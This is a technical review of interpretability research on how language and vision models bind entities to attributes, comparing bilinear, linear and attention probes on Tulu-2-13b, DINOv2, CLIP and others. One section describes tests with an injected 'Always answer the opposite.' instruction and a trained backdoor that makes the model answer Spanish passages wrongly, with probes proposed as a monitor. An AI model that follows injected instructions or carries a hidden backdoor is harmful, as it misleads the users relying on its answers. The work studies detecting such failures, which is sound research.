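The bilinear probe uses W = US²Uᵀ and reads the activations in layer 15, five layers before the layer used to find the words.

The probe uses U for both positions, even though H has separate directions for people and countries. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model looks up the person's label at around layer 15 and the country's label at around layer 30. They suspect that the two labels are the same vector at layer 15 and that the one at the country changes afterwards. If so, U is the right choice for both at layer 15. They don't test this separately and say that the probe's results ultimately justify the design. Using U for both positions also makes the score the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which of the two words is the entity. The linear probes provide that information, because they have already identified one word as a name and the other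 as a country.

#### A small example

Suppose an activation has only three numbers. The first two depend on the word, and the third is a label of +1 or −1:

- "Alice": (2, 0, 1)
- "France": (0, 2, 1)
- "Bob": (0, 2, −1)
- "Thailand": (2, 0, −1)

Suppose also that, once the labels are gone, small changes affect the model's chance of a right answer as follows:

F(x, y) = ½ + x₃y₃.

Adding 0.5 to the third number of both activations raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.75. Adding 0.5 to only one of them has no effect, and adding 0.5 to one and −0.5 to the other lowers the chance to 0.25. The only nonzero second derivative is the one for x₃ and y₃, which is 1. So H is zero except for a 1 in its bottom right corner, and the score is the product of the two labels.

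| Pair | Ordinary dot product | Score from H |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and France | 1 | 1 |
| Bob and France | 3 | −1 |
| Alice and Thailand | 3 | −1 |
| Bob and Thailand | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary dot product would assign France to Bob because the parts of the activations that depend on the words happen to be similar. The score from H leaves out those parts and assigns France to Alice.

### Swaps within the subspace

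If the 50 directions contain the labels and nothing else, exchanging that part of two people's activations should exchange their countries. With P = UUᵀ, which keeps only the part of an activation within the subspace, the swap is

new h_Alice = (I − P) h_Alice + P h_Bob

new h_Bob = (I − P) h_Bob + P h_Alice.

Feng and colleagues made such swaps at every layer, in 200 passages with three people and three countries. After each swap they asked about all three people and recorded the lowest of the three accuracies, so a swap that disturbed the person not being swapped would also score badly. They tested the countries the same way, using V.

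Fifty directions were enough to exchange any two people, including the third, even though the passages used to compute H had only two. No random subspace of any size moved the labels without also moving the words.

A subspace that Feng and colleagues trained by gradient descent did worse. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a subspace until swapping within it produces the desired answers. The subspace was trained on passages with two people, and it could swap the first and second person but not the second and third. DAS therefore seems to have found directions that worked for the swap it was trained on but didn't capture the labels in general.

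Feng and colleagues also built a subspace directly from the average differences between the labels of all three people. The Hessian subspace was better at swapping the second and third people, even though it was built with less information about the third. They suggest that the averages may include differences unrelated to binding, or that the labels may vary from passage to passage.

### Recovering whole passages

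A swap test shows that the model uses information in the subspace. Feng and colleagues tested whether a probe can read the pairings from that subspace by running the full method on passages with two people and comparing its output with the true facts.

The probe was scored on two measures. Exact match is the share of passages for which the probe returns all six facts and nothing else. The Jaccard index is the number of facts that appear in both the probe's list and the true list, divided by the number that appear in either. If a probe returns six facts and five are right, the index is 5/7, or about 0.71, but the passage counts as a failure under exact match.

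For comparison, they asked the model itself who was in the passage and then asked for each person's country, occupation and food. They restricted its answers to the relevant lists of words.

| Passages | Exact match, probe | Exact match, asking the model | Jaccard, probe | Jaccard, asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
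| Spanish | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

On the templates, the bilinear probe recovers the facts almost perfectly. On the stories, its Jaccard index is still close to the model's, but it gets every fact right in only 55 percent of passages, compared with 93 percent for asking the model. Asking is therefore the better way to get a complete and correct list of facts, at least when nothing leads the model to answer wrongly.

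The four linear probes cause much of this loss. The table shows how often each one finds exactly the right set of words in a passage.

| Passages | Names | Countries | Occupations | Foods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.58 |

If their errors were independent, all four would succeed in about 68 percent of the stories and 35 percent of the Spanish passages. The full method's exact-match scores are 55 and 26 percent, so where it found all the words, it would have paired them all correctly in roughly four-fifths of the stories and three-quarters of the Spanish passages. The errors probably aren't fully independent, so these are rough estimates, but they suggest that the pairing carries over to new kinds of text better than the exact-match scores imply.

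#### Replacing the subspace

Feng and colleagues then kept the linear probes and replaced the Hessian score with a dot product in another subspace. They tried a 50-dimensional DAS subspace, a one-dimensional DAS subspace, and a random 50-dimensional subspace. With all three, exact match fell from 0.97 to 0.00 on the templates and was at most 0.01 on the stories and translations.

The Jaccard index on the templates fell only to between 0.33 and 0.35. A probe that found every word but gave every attribute to the same person would get three facts right and three wrong, giving a Jaccard index of 3/9, or 0.33, and an exact match of zero. The replacement scores therefore seem to have lost almost all information about which attribute belongs to which person, while the linear probes still found the words.

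This is good evidence that the choice of score matters, and that some subspaces that work for a swap don't work for reading the pairings. But the comparison changes the weighting as well as the subspace, because the Hessian score weights its directions by strength and the replacements weight theirs equally. It therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the weights.

### When the model gives wrong answers

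Asking the model is simpler than probing it and usually more accurate, so a probe is most useful when the model's answers can't be trusted. Feng and colleagues tested three such cases.

In the first test, they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite." before each passage to imitate a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. In the second, they trained the model further to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish passages, which created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger.

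| Test | Passages | Exact match, probe | Exact match, asking the model | Jaccard, probe | Jaccard, asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Templates | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Injection | Stories | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Injection | Spanish | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Backdoor | Spanish | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The injected instruction had almost no effect on the probe. It could have had one, because it came before the passage and attention could have carried its influence into every later activation. If it had come after the passage, causal masking would have guaranteed this result. The test was still fairly easy, because computing the right answer helps a model give the opposite answer, so one would expect the facts to be in its activations. The instruction also didn't reverse everything the model said, since a Jaccard index of about 0.5 corresponds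 to getting four of the six facts right.

The backdoor is a harder test because the additional training changes the model's weights and could have changed the labels or the directions that represent the words. The probe's exact match fell from 0.26 to 0.09, so it recovered the complete set of facts in fewer than one in ten Spanish passages. Its Jaccard index fell less, from 0.78 to 0.68, which means it got nearly five of the six facts right in a typical passage. The model's own answers were always wrong. A monitor could therefore use the probe to detect that the answers disagreed with the activations, but could not rely on it to recover every fact in a passage.

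The third test concerned gender bias. Each of its 400 passages gave two people's occupations and countries, then the gender of the person living in each country. For example, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO lives in Canada. The person in Singapore is male. The person in Canada is female. To determine the CEO's gender, the model has to link the occupation to the gender through the country. The test compared the probe's score for "CEO" paired with "female" to its score for "CEO" paired with "male". Half the passages had the last two sentences reversed so that sentence order alone would not give the answer.

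Both the model's answers and the probe were more accurate when the genders fitted the stereotype than when they didn't, but the gap was much smaller for the probe. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias influences both how the model binds a gender to a person as it reads and how it answers afterwards. A probe on the bindings can avoid only the second effect.

They argue from the three tests that a model may keep an accurate record of its input even when its answers are wrong. The results support this for the simple facts tested, but don't show that the probe would work on a model whose training had changed how it stores facts. Exact match dropped under the backdoor, which suggests that even training aimed only at the answers can make the facts harder to read.

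### Word order and distance

The score might reflect the distance between words, or their order, instead of the text's meaning. To test distance, Feng and colleagues added descriptions between a name and its country, as in "Alice, a dedicated advocate who cultivates rare plants, lives in Germany". The probe did no worse on these longer sentences.

They also varied the order of the names and countries. The probe did well when both names came before both countries ("Alice and Bob live in France and Thailand respectively") and when the second country came before its resident ("Thailand is where Bob lives"). It also handled "The former lives in France. The latter lives in Thailand." When they plotted the scores for sentences like these, "the former" and "the latter" had the same label as the person each referred to.

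The exception was a nested order, such as "Alice and Bob are friends. The latter lives in Thailand. The former lives in France." Alice is named first, but Bob's country comes first. A probe that matched names to countries in order would always be wrong, and one that assigned each country at random would get both right 25 percent of the time. The probe's exact match was 44 percent, so the score reflects the meaning of the text but is also influenced by order.

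In 78 percent of the failures, the probe assigned both countries to the same person. When Feng and colleagues required it to give each person a different country, exact match rose to 76 percent. This requirement makes the task easier, since a random choice would then be right half the time. It also relies on knowing that the two people live in different countries, which may not be the case in ordinary text.

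Feng and colleagues suggest that the model's own labels depend partly on order, which would agree with the order index that Dai and colleagues found in 2024. As further evidence, they cite sentences such as "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Thailand, lives in France". Asking the model failed badly on these sentences, while the probe did about as well as on the other nested passages. But the model's main error was to name Alice as both the first and the second person in the passage, which is a mistake about who is mentioned and so is weaker evidence about how the model links people to countries.

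### Three people

In a passage about three people, such as "Greg lives in Peru. Laura lives in Italy. Kevin lives in Japan.", the score separated Greg's words from the others but didn't clearly separate Laura's from Kevin's. Swapping Laura's and Kevin's components in the same subspace still swapped their countries, so the subspace must contain the difference between their labels.

Feng and colleagues suggest that some of the 50 directions may be unrelated to binding. Swapping along those directions would do no harm, because the model doesn't use them to pair people with countries, but they would add noise to the score. They also mention that the subspace may capture the labels incompletely.

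The form of the score could contribute as well. A product of two labels is not largest when the labels are equal. Suppose the three labels lie on a line at +1, −1 and −2. The score of the second country with each person is then

- with the first person: (−1)(+1) = −1
- with the second person: (−1)(−1) = 1
- with the third person: (−1)(−2) = 2.

The method would assign the second country to the third person, even though that country's label equals the second person's. A swap would still work perfectly, because it exchanges the labels −1 and −2 without multiplying them. The problem can't arise with two people whose labels lie on opposite sides of zero. A score based on the distance between labels would avoid it, as would labels of equal length. It is unknown whether this happens in Tulu-2-13b, since the real subspace has 50 dimensions and the labels need not lie on a line.

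The full results in the tables apply only to passages with two people. Feng and colleagues say that their method may be too noisy for longer lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* found that models also rely on copied names and pointers in such lists, and a score built from matching labels might miss these.

### What the method cannot express

The method only finds words from its four lists. It would miss that a person lives in Portugal, because Portugal isn't among the 16 countries. Adding Portugal would require new activations to calculate its direction.

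The bilinear score also doesn't identify the kind of relation. The method infers it from the type of attribute, so it treats every country as a place where someone lives and every food as something they like to eat. If a passage said that Alice was born in France and lives in Thailand, the method would at best report that she lives in both. Dai and colleagues' relation index, which distinguishes a birthplace from a home, might supply the relation.

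The third step of the method always picks the name with the highest score, however low. The method therefore assigns a resident to every country in the passage, even one mentioned only as a holiday destination. A minimum score could in principle prevent this, but Dai and colleagues' first study found similar order coordinates for objects and boxes that the text didn't relate, so a high score may sometimes reflect a shared place in the order without any stated relation.

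### Newer models

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama-2-13b-chat, with mostly similar results. That model has the same base as Tulu-2-13b, so it adds little evidence about other model families. No one appears to have published a replication of the Hessian method on a model from 2025 or 2026. Compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a 13B model, since calculating H took about five hours on at most four A100 GPUs.

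The closest follow-up is Dai and colleagues' study of the entity–relation grid, which used Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. On the gender-bias passages, they read the entity index from the activation at "male" or "female" and used it to work out which person the word described. This method was right 95 percent of the time when the genders fitted the stereotype and 94 percent when they did not. They report higher accuracy than the Hessian method, but they used its published accuracies and did not rerun it on the same models, so some of the improvement may come from the newer models.

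Dai and colleagues' method needs only one activation for each attribute, but someone still has to match the resulting index to a person. The Hessian score uses a second activation to make that match. Dai and colleagues also looked for their indices in a standard collection of real documents, and found them when the text resembled the passages used to fit the probe.

In Bogdan and Lindsey's results on Qwen3-32B, the first character's trait remained readable deep into the passage, even where the text described someone else. A propositional probe runs at every position, so in longer texts it might detect the trait there and assign it to the wrong person. The risk may be small, because the model encoded the previous character's trait in different directions from the current one's, and a probe trained on one set of directions might not detect the other.

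Pairwise probes have had mixed results on other kinds of relation. *H-Probes* (2026) looked for tree structure in the activations of two 14-billion-parameter models as they worked through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The probe's distances correlated with the true distances with a coefficient of at most 0.29 for a reasoning model and 0.26 for a chat model. Both correlations were above the shuffled-label baselines, but even the higher one accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation.

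*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) fitted a separate bilinear probe to each relation in facts learned during training. A model has the "reversal curse" if it learns a fact in one direction but cannot answer a question about it in the other. In models without this problem, the probe's accuracy rose sharply in layers 6 to 9. This shows that a bilinear form can also describe relations stored in the weights, but not that such a probe can read pairings that are new in each passage.

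A bilinear probe cannot match two vectors by their label if one of them lacks it. In *Before the Choice* (2026), linear probes read a model's choice from its activations with an accuracy of about 0.97 to 1.00, depending on the layer, but a bilinear probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt gave explicitly under arbitrary names such as "c1" or "A1". The bilinear probe compared an activation from the current prompt with a fixed average embedding for each name. If the model binds by matching labels, the probe would have had nothing to match, because a fixed embedding contains the name but no binding vector from the current prompt.

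## How much do linear, quadratic and multi-position probes differ on the same model?

The probe scores in the last two sections come from different models and tasks, so they can't show how much the form of a probe matters. Measuring that requires training several kinds of probe on the same activations. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* did this for language models, layer by layer, but only for relations learned in training. The most direct comparisons for binding come from vision transformers.

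A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and treats each patch as a token with its own activation in each layer. Many also have a summary token, an extra position that collects information about the whole image.

The algebra of additive probes is the same for images and text, but the two settings differ in other ways. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so any patch can receive information from any other. Patches of one object also tend to look alike and lie close together, while the words "Alice" and "France" don't resemble each other. A probe on images can therefore score well using clues that random pairings remove from a text experiment. So the ranking of the probe types is more likely to hold for text than the size of the gaps between them.

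### Do two patches belong to the same object?

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe can predict from the activations of two image patches whether the patches show the same object. This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied the beakers. They used ADE20K, a set of photographs with outlined objects, and DINOv2-Large, a 24-layer vision transformer trained without human labels. Each image has 1,369 patches.

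They compared several probes. Each takes the activations x and y and gives a probability that the patches belong together:

- The linear probe scores w·x + w·y + b. It uses the same weights for both patches because their order doesn't matter.
- The diagonal probe scores w₁x₁y₁ + w₂x₂y₂ + … + b. It multiplies each component of x only by the same component of y.
- The bilinear probe scores xᵀWy + b, without that restriction. Li and colleagues call it "quadratic".
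- The object-identity probe reads each patch separately. It turns x into a list of probabilities p that the patch belongs to object 1, object 2 and so on, does the same for y to get q, and scores the pair by p·q, the probability that both patches get the same number.

They also tried a version of the last probe that uses classes, such as "car" or "chair", instead of individual objects.

The matrix W is symmetric, and the researchers trained it in a way that favours a low rank, which means that it relies on a small number of directions. One can then write the bilinear score as

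s₁(u₁·x)(u₁·y) + s₂(u₂·x)(u₂·y) + … + b,

where each u is a direction in activation space and each s is +1 or −1. A direction with s = +1 raises the score when the two patches have the same sign along it.

A small example shows what the diagonal probe can miss. Suppose an activation has two components, and that their sum x₁ + x₂ is the object's label while their difference x₁ − x₂ describes the patch's appearance. The bilinear probe can compute the product of the labels, (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂). With equal weights, the diagonal probe computes

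x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = ½(x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂)(y₁ − y₂).

This mixes the match between labels with the match in appearance, and no choice of weights completely removes the appearance term while keeping the label term.

#### Which probe did best

The bilinear probe was the most accurate at every layer from the middle layers onward. The diagonal probe was less accurate but still clearly beat the linear one. Li and colleagues conclude that the signal is quadratic and spread over many components.

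The bilinear probe reached 90.2 percent accuracy at layer 18. Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6 percent of the time. The probe made about 64 percent fewer errors than that baseline. A single threshold on the distance between the two patches' embeddings reached 77.2 percent, which is a fairer baseline.

The linear probe can score above the baseline here, unlike in the ideal case with Alice and Bob, because photographs are not balanced. Two patches that both look like sky usually belong to the same sky, so a probe can add up how sky-like each patch is without comparing them.

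The object-identity probe also did worse than the bilinear probe. The researchers attribute this to the information it loses by sorting each patch into a fixed set of objects. It is also harder to train, because objects are numbered arbitrarily and training has to match the probe's numbers to the true objects in every image. Part of the gap may therefore come from training rather than from how the model stores the signal. The bilinear probe's lead over the class probe is easier to interpret. Knowing that two patches both show a car isn't enough to decide whether they show the same car, so this lead suggests that the bilinear probe detects something more specific than class.

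#### Other models

The researchers then trained bilinear probes on six other vision transformers. The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer.

| Model | What it was trained to do | Accuracy | Share of baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | Give consistent outputs for different views of an image | 86.7% | 51% |
| DINOv2-Base | Same | 87.5% | 54% |
| DINOv2-Large | Same | 90.2% | 64% |
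| DINOv2-Giant | Same | 88.8% | 59% |
| ViT-L | Predict an image's category | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP | Match images to captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| Masked autoencoder | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% |

Except for DINOv2-Giant, the models in the last four rows are large networks of a similar design, so architecture alone doesn't produce a strong signal. Training seems to matter more, although the comparison isn't perfectly even. To give CLIP the same patches as DINOv2, each image was enlarged and cut into several crops. Two patches of one object could then end up in different crops, where attention could not connect them, which may have lowered CLIP's score.

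*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) repeats part of the comparison on other photographs, with equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. CLIP scored 0.85 and the masked autoencoder 0.54, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This supports the finding that the masked autoencoder has little of the signal.

#### What the average accuracy hides

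Singal also found that accuracy on pairs of patches from the same object fell from 97.5 percent when the object covered two to four patches to 61.6 percent when it covered 64 or more. Distance accounts for most of this drop, since only a large object can contain two patches that are far apart. Among objects of similar size, the probes were still less likely to link distant patches than close ones.

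The probes were also 12 to 13 points less likely to recognise that two patches came from different objects if both objects belonged to the same class, such as two chairs. A simple threshold on the similarity of the activations had a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so similar features don't explain all of the probes' gap.

With all three probes, the estimated probability that two patches of one object belong together fell with distance, but the size of the drop varied. In DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, it fell between near and far pairs by 0.19 with the bilinear probe, 0.33 with the diagonal probe and 0.44 with a small neural network. A ranking of probes by average score may therefore not hold for every kind of pair. Singal calls the diagonal probe "linear" because it takes a weighted sum of products, but it is different from the linear probe that Li and colleagues used.

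#### Identical objects

Li and colleagues edited a photograph to contain two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat, so that appearance could not distinguish the identical cars. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the bilinear probe increasingly separated the individual objects. In later layers, it treated all the red cars as one object.

The model must use position to tell identical cars apart. Attention computes the same queries, keys and outputs for two patches that look the same and have the same positional information, so their activations stay equal. The researchers found that linear probes became worse at reading a patch's coordinates at layer 21, near the end of the network, which is consistent with the model no longer distinguishing the cars. In Dai and colleagues' text experiments, by contrast, the labels followed order of mention rather than token position.

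They also placed four copies of a car in one image, subtracted the activations of one copy from the corresponding activations of the other three, and applied principal component analysis to the differences, which formed three separate clusters along the first three components. This resembles the binding subspace in language models, but the result comes from a single constructed image.

### Does the vision transformer use the signal?

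Li and colleagues correlated the bilinear probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next. On an image with two identical cars and a boat, the correlations in the middle layers were 0.163 and 0.201. Both were statistically significant, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation. The researchers point out that attention has many other functions. They didn't test whether removing the signal the probe reads changes attention, so the result doesn't show that the signal guides attention.

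They did test how disrupting the signal affected other tasks. At layer 18, they used the probe's matrix W to pick out a "binding" component of each activation, then shuffled these components among the patches of an image. They retrained one linear classifier for semantic segmentation, which labels every patch with a category, and another for instance segmentation, which separates individual objects. They scored both by the overlap between the predicted and true regions. They also measured the loss on DINO's main training objective, where lower is better.

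| Components shuffled | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |

Instance segmentation lost about a fifth of its score and semantic segmentation about a ninth, as one would expect if the component mainly carries information about which object a patch belongs to. But the component may carry other features too, and any large disturbance at layer 18 might reduce these scores. The researchers report no control in which they shuffled a random component of the same size.

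In the opposite test, Li and colleagues used the true outlines to replace each patch's binding component with the average for its object. Instance segmentation rose from 35.1 to 37.0 percent. Semantic segmentation rose to 44.9 percent with a half-strength edit but fell to 43.6 percent at full strength. The gain in instance segmentation is small, given that the edit gave the classifier information about the right answer. Li and colleagues say that they don't establish a causal relationship between binding and performance on such tasks.

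### How much information does each probe find?

Huang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the study of patches, compared probes on a different question. They asked how much a representation reveals about which colours go with which shapes. Accuracy is an awkward measure for this, because a probe can improve its guesses just by noticing that the image contains something red. Their measure is the mutual information between the representation Z and the object code O, the list of colour–shape combinations that are present:

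I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O given Z).

They can calculate H(O), the initial uncertainty about the objects, because they generate the images themselves. To estimate H(O given Z), they train a probe to predict the objects and use its loss on new images, measured in bits. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so a weak probe makes the representation seem less informative than it is.

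They then subtract the information about the feature code F, which records only the colours and shapes that are present:

I(O; Z given F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z).

The subtraction is valid because the objects determine the features.

#### The images

Eight colours and eight shapes give 64 possible objects. For each image, Huang and colleagues choose six colours and six shapes at random, then choose 18 of the 36 combinations so that every chosen colour and shape appears at least once. They place the 18 objects at random locations without overlap. The test images use sets of colours and shapes that don't occur together in the training images, so a probe can't succeed by memorising scenes.

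On the test images, the uncertainty about the objects is 39.9 bits, of which 7.0 bits concern the features. Someone who knows the six colours and six shapes still faces about 8 billion possible sets of objects, which corresponds to the remaining 32.9 bits. A perfect representation would contain all 32.9 bits of this binding information.

#### The results

Huang and colleagues trained three types of probe on the summary token in DINOv2-Large: a linear probe, a one-vector quadratic probe and a four-layer neural network with about 3 million parameters. They also trained an attention probe on all the patches. This probe learns a query vector for each possible object, uses it to weight every patch, and takes the weighted average of the patches' activations. A one-vector quadratic probe then reads this average.

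| Probe | Bits still uncertain | Bits about objects | Bits after the feature correction | Share of 32.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, summary token | 34.2 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| Quadratic, summary token | 22.0 | 17.9 | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| Deep network, summary token | 20.6 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| Attention, all patches | 3.1 | 36.8 | 31.0 | 94.1% |

A probe that recovered all the colours and shapes in an image, but nothing about how they were combined, would leave 32.9 bits of uncertainty. The linear probe left slightly more. It would have looked better judged by accuracy alone, because it made 37 percent fewer errors than a baseline that always answers "absent".

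The linear probe's share of 0.8 percent depends on a choice in the correction. For every probe on the summary token, Huang and colleagues subtracted 5.4 bits, the amount of feature information that a quadratic probe recovers there. A linear probe recovers only 2.6 bits. Subtracting 2.6 bits instead raises the linear probe's share to about 9 percent, which is still far below the quadratic probe's share.

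The probes predict the 64 possible objects one after another, and each receives the correct answers for the objects before it. The quadratic probe can multiply these answers by components of the summary token, so some of its advantage might come from the answers. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a quadratic probe without them. Its loss was 27.3 bits, compared with 22.0 for the quadratic probe that received the answers, but still well below the 34.2 bits of the linear probe, which also received them.

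They also tested whether the quadratic probe needs a separate matrix for every object. In a simpler version, all red objects share one set of weights and all squares share another:

score for "red square" = (U_red x)·(V_square x) + b.

This probe had a sixth as many parameters, and its loss was only 2.4 bits higher. Much of the binding information in the summary token therefore has a regular form that the probe can read by multiplying a part related to colour by a part related to shape.

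### Two ways for a linear probe to fail

On DINOv2-Large, replacing the linear probe with a quadratic probe at the same position raises the share from 0.8 to 37.9 percent. The linear probe fails partly because it adds its inputs where it should multiply them. Its result alone could give the mistaken impression that the model hardly represents which colour goes with which shape. The deep network adds only 4.5 points to the quadratic probe's share, although it has about 46 times as many parameters, so more complicated probes at this position seem unlikely to recover much more.

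The other reason is that the probe reads too few positions. When the probe can read all the patches, the share rises from 42.4 to 94.1 percent. No probe on the summary token came close to that, which suggests that the summary token contains little of this information.

The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the two causes, because Huang and colleagues don't report an attention probe with a linear final step. Without that result, it is unclear how much of the 94.1 percent requires multiplication once the probe has found the right patches.

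When the object in question is present, the attention probe almost always gives the highest weight to a patch that shows it. A red square has its colour and shape in the same place, so the probe can read both there. This differs from the labelling scheme for text, where the person (Alice) and the country (France) are at different positions. The study of patches is closer to the text case because its bilinear probe has to compare two positions. That probe resembles the score that Feng and colleagues used to match people with countries.

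How a probe combines the positions matters too. Huang and colleagues also tested probes that joined the summary token to a plain average of all the patches. On images drawn from seven colours and seven shapes, these probes recovered 41.8 percent of the corrected information in DINOv2-Large. The images differ from those in the main experiment, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but averaging all the patches doesn't seem to provide what the attention probe gets by selecting among them. The share also depended on the images. In scenes of 3D objects, it rose from 45.0 to 58.7 percent when a higher camera angle made the objects hide less of each other.

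A patch can also contain information about other parts of the image. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, trained linear probes on patches from photographs with several objects. They balanced how often the objects appeared together, so that a cat's presence, for example, would not reveal whether there was also a chair. From patches of one object, the probes still identified another object in the same photograph far more often than chance.

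### When a linear probe succeeds

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports much better results for linear probes. CLIP turns an image into one vector and a caption into another. For scenes with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube, Koishigarina et al. trained a separate linear probe for each type of object to predict its colour. The probes chose among eight colours, with 96 percent accuracy for images and 100 percent for captions.

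These scores are less impressive than the 12 percent chance rate suggests, because a probe that knew the two colours in the scene but not which object had which would be right about half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained control encoders to register which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Linear probes on these reached 66 percent for images and 85 percent for captions. Probes on the original CLIP scored higher in both cases, so its vectors seem to contain some binding information that a linear probe can read.

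This is consistent with the algebra, because a linear probe can read a pairing if the model has already multiplied the features together. The scenes also had only two objects, while Huang and colleagues' images had 18. With many objects, the linear probes' accuracy fell to about 60 percent for images but stayed above 80 percent for captions. The captions are the closest to a language task in these comparisons, but each vector summarises a whole caption, so it is more like the activation at the end of a question than the one at "France".

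CLIP also shows why Huang and colleagues caution that a model need not use the information a probe can decode. CLIP itself compares an image with a caption by taking the dot product of their vectors. When Koishigarina and colleagues gave it the right caption and one with the colours swapped, it chose correctly only 58 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. They then left CLIP unchanged but learned a matrix A and scored each pair by

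(image vector)ᵀ A (caption vector).

Accuracy rose to 95 percent. Both scores are bilinear, since the dot product is the case where A is the identity matrix. A bilinear score can therefore also miss a pairing if its matrix compares the wrong directions.

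## Does a pairwise probe read the relation or compute it?

If the activations at "Alice" and "France" contain nothing about the pairing except their labels, a bilinear probe has to compare the labels itself, and its success may reflect the probe's computation rather than the model's. For example, a network could put matching labels on people and countries but have no later step that compares them. A bilinear probe would recover every pairing from its activations, even though the network couldn't answer where Alice lives.

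### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised the general form of this objection in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, before anyone applied it to binding. They asked whether a probe's high accuracy shows that the activations encode a grammatical property or only that the probe has learned the task. They designed the random-label tests mentioned earlier, which they call control tasks, to find out. For part-of-speech tagging, which sorts words into 45 categories such as nouns and verbs, they assigned each word a random category and kept it the same in every sentence. For parse trees, where the probe has to find the word that a given word depends on, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last.

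Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real task | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Part of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | Part of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear | Parse tree | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
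| Bilinear, with dropout | Parse tree | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Network with one hidden layer | Parse tree | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The linear probe and the small network tag words equally well, but the small network learns random categories almost as easily as real ones, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The bilinear probe also memorizes a lot, though less with dropout, which randomly blanks out inputs during training. In one experiment, it found 89.7 percent of the parse-tree links on ELMo and still found 79.9 percent on an untrained version of ELMo.

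Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe computed the result entirely by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model for the category instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48 percent on random categories, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that scores on random labels measure only the probe's contribution.

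High selectivity doesn't show that a pairwise probe reads the relation rather than computing it, although the survey by Barez and colleagues takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Suppose a control task gives each combination of a name and a country a random "yes" or "no" that stays the same in all passages. In the ideal case with two pairs, a probe that reads only the labels is right 100 percent of the time on the real task and 50 percent on the control. Its selectivity is 50 points, even though it compared the labels itself. The control rules out only memorized combinations of words.

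A control can also change the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used such controls on probes that predicted whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Success depended on how early in the reasoning the activation came, so one control gave all activations from the same place a single random label. Another shuffled the real labels among activations from the same place. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled labels.

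For binding, such a control could assign each person the next person's country, and give the last person the first country. Suppose there are three pairs, whose labels e₁, e₂ and e₃ have length one and are at right angles, and that a person and their country have the same label. A bilinear probe solves the real task with

W = e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ + e₃e₃ᵀ

and the control task with

W = e₁e₂ᵀ + e₂e₃ᵀ + e₃e₁ᵀ.

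Both matrices score the intended pairs 1 and all others 0, so the selectivity is 100 − 100 = 0. If W is unconstrained, the probe learns the false pairings as easily as the true ones. Its accuracy then shows that the activations contain the labels, but the training data determine which labels it treats as a match. Feng and colleagues' score is less open to this criticism because they derived its matrix from the model's answers and didn't fit it to correct pairs.

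### What an unlimited probe could recover

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, called the choice between reading a property and learning the task a "false dichotomy". They start from the fact that processing cannot add information. If S is the text, R the model's activations and T the property the probe predicts, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

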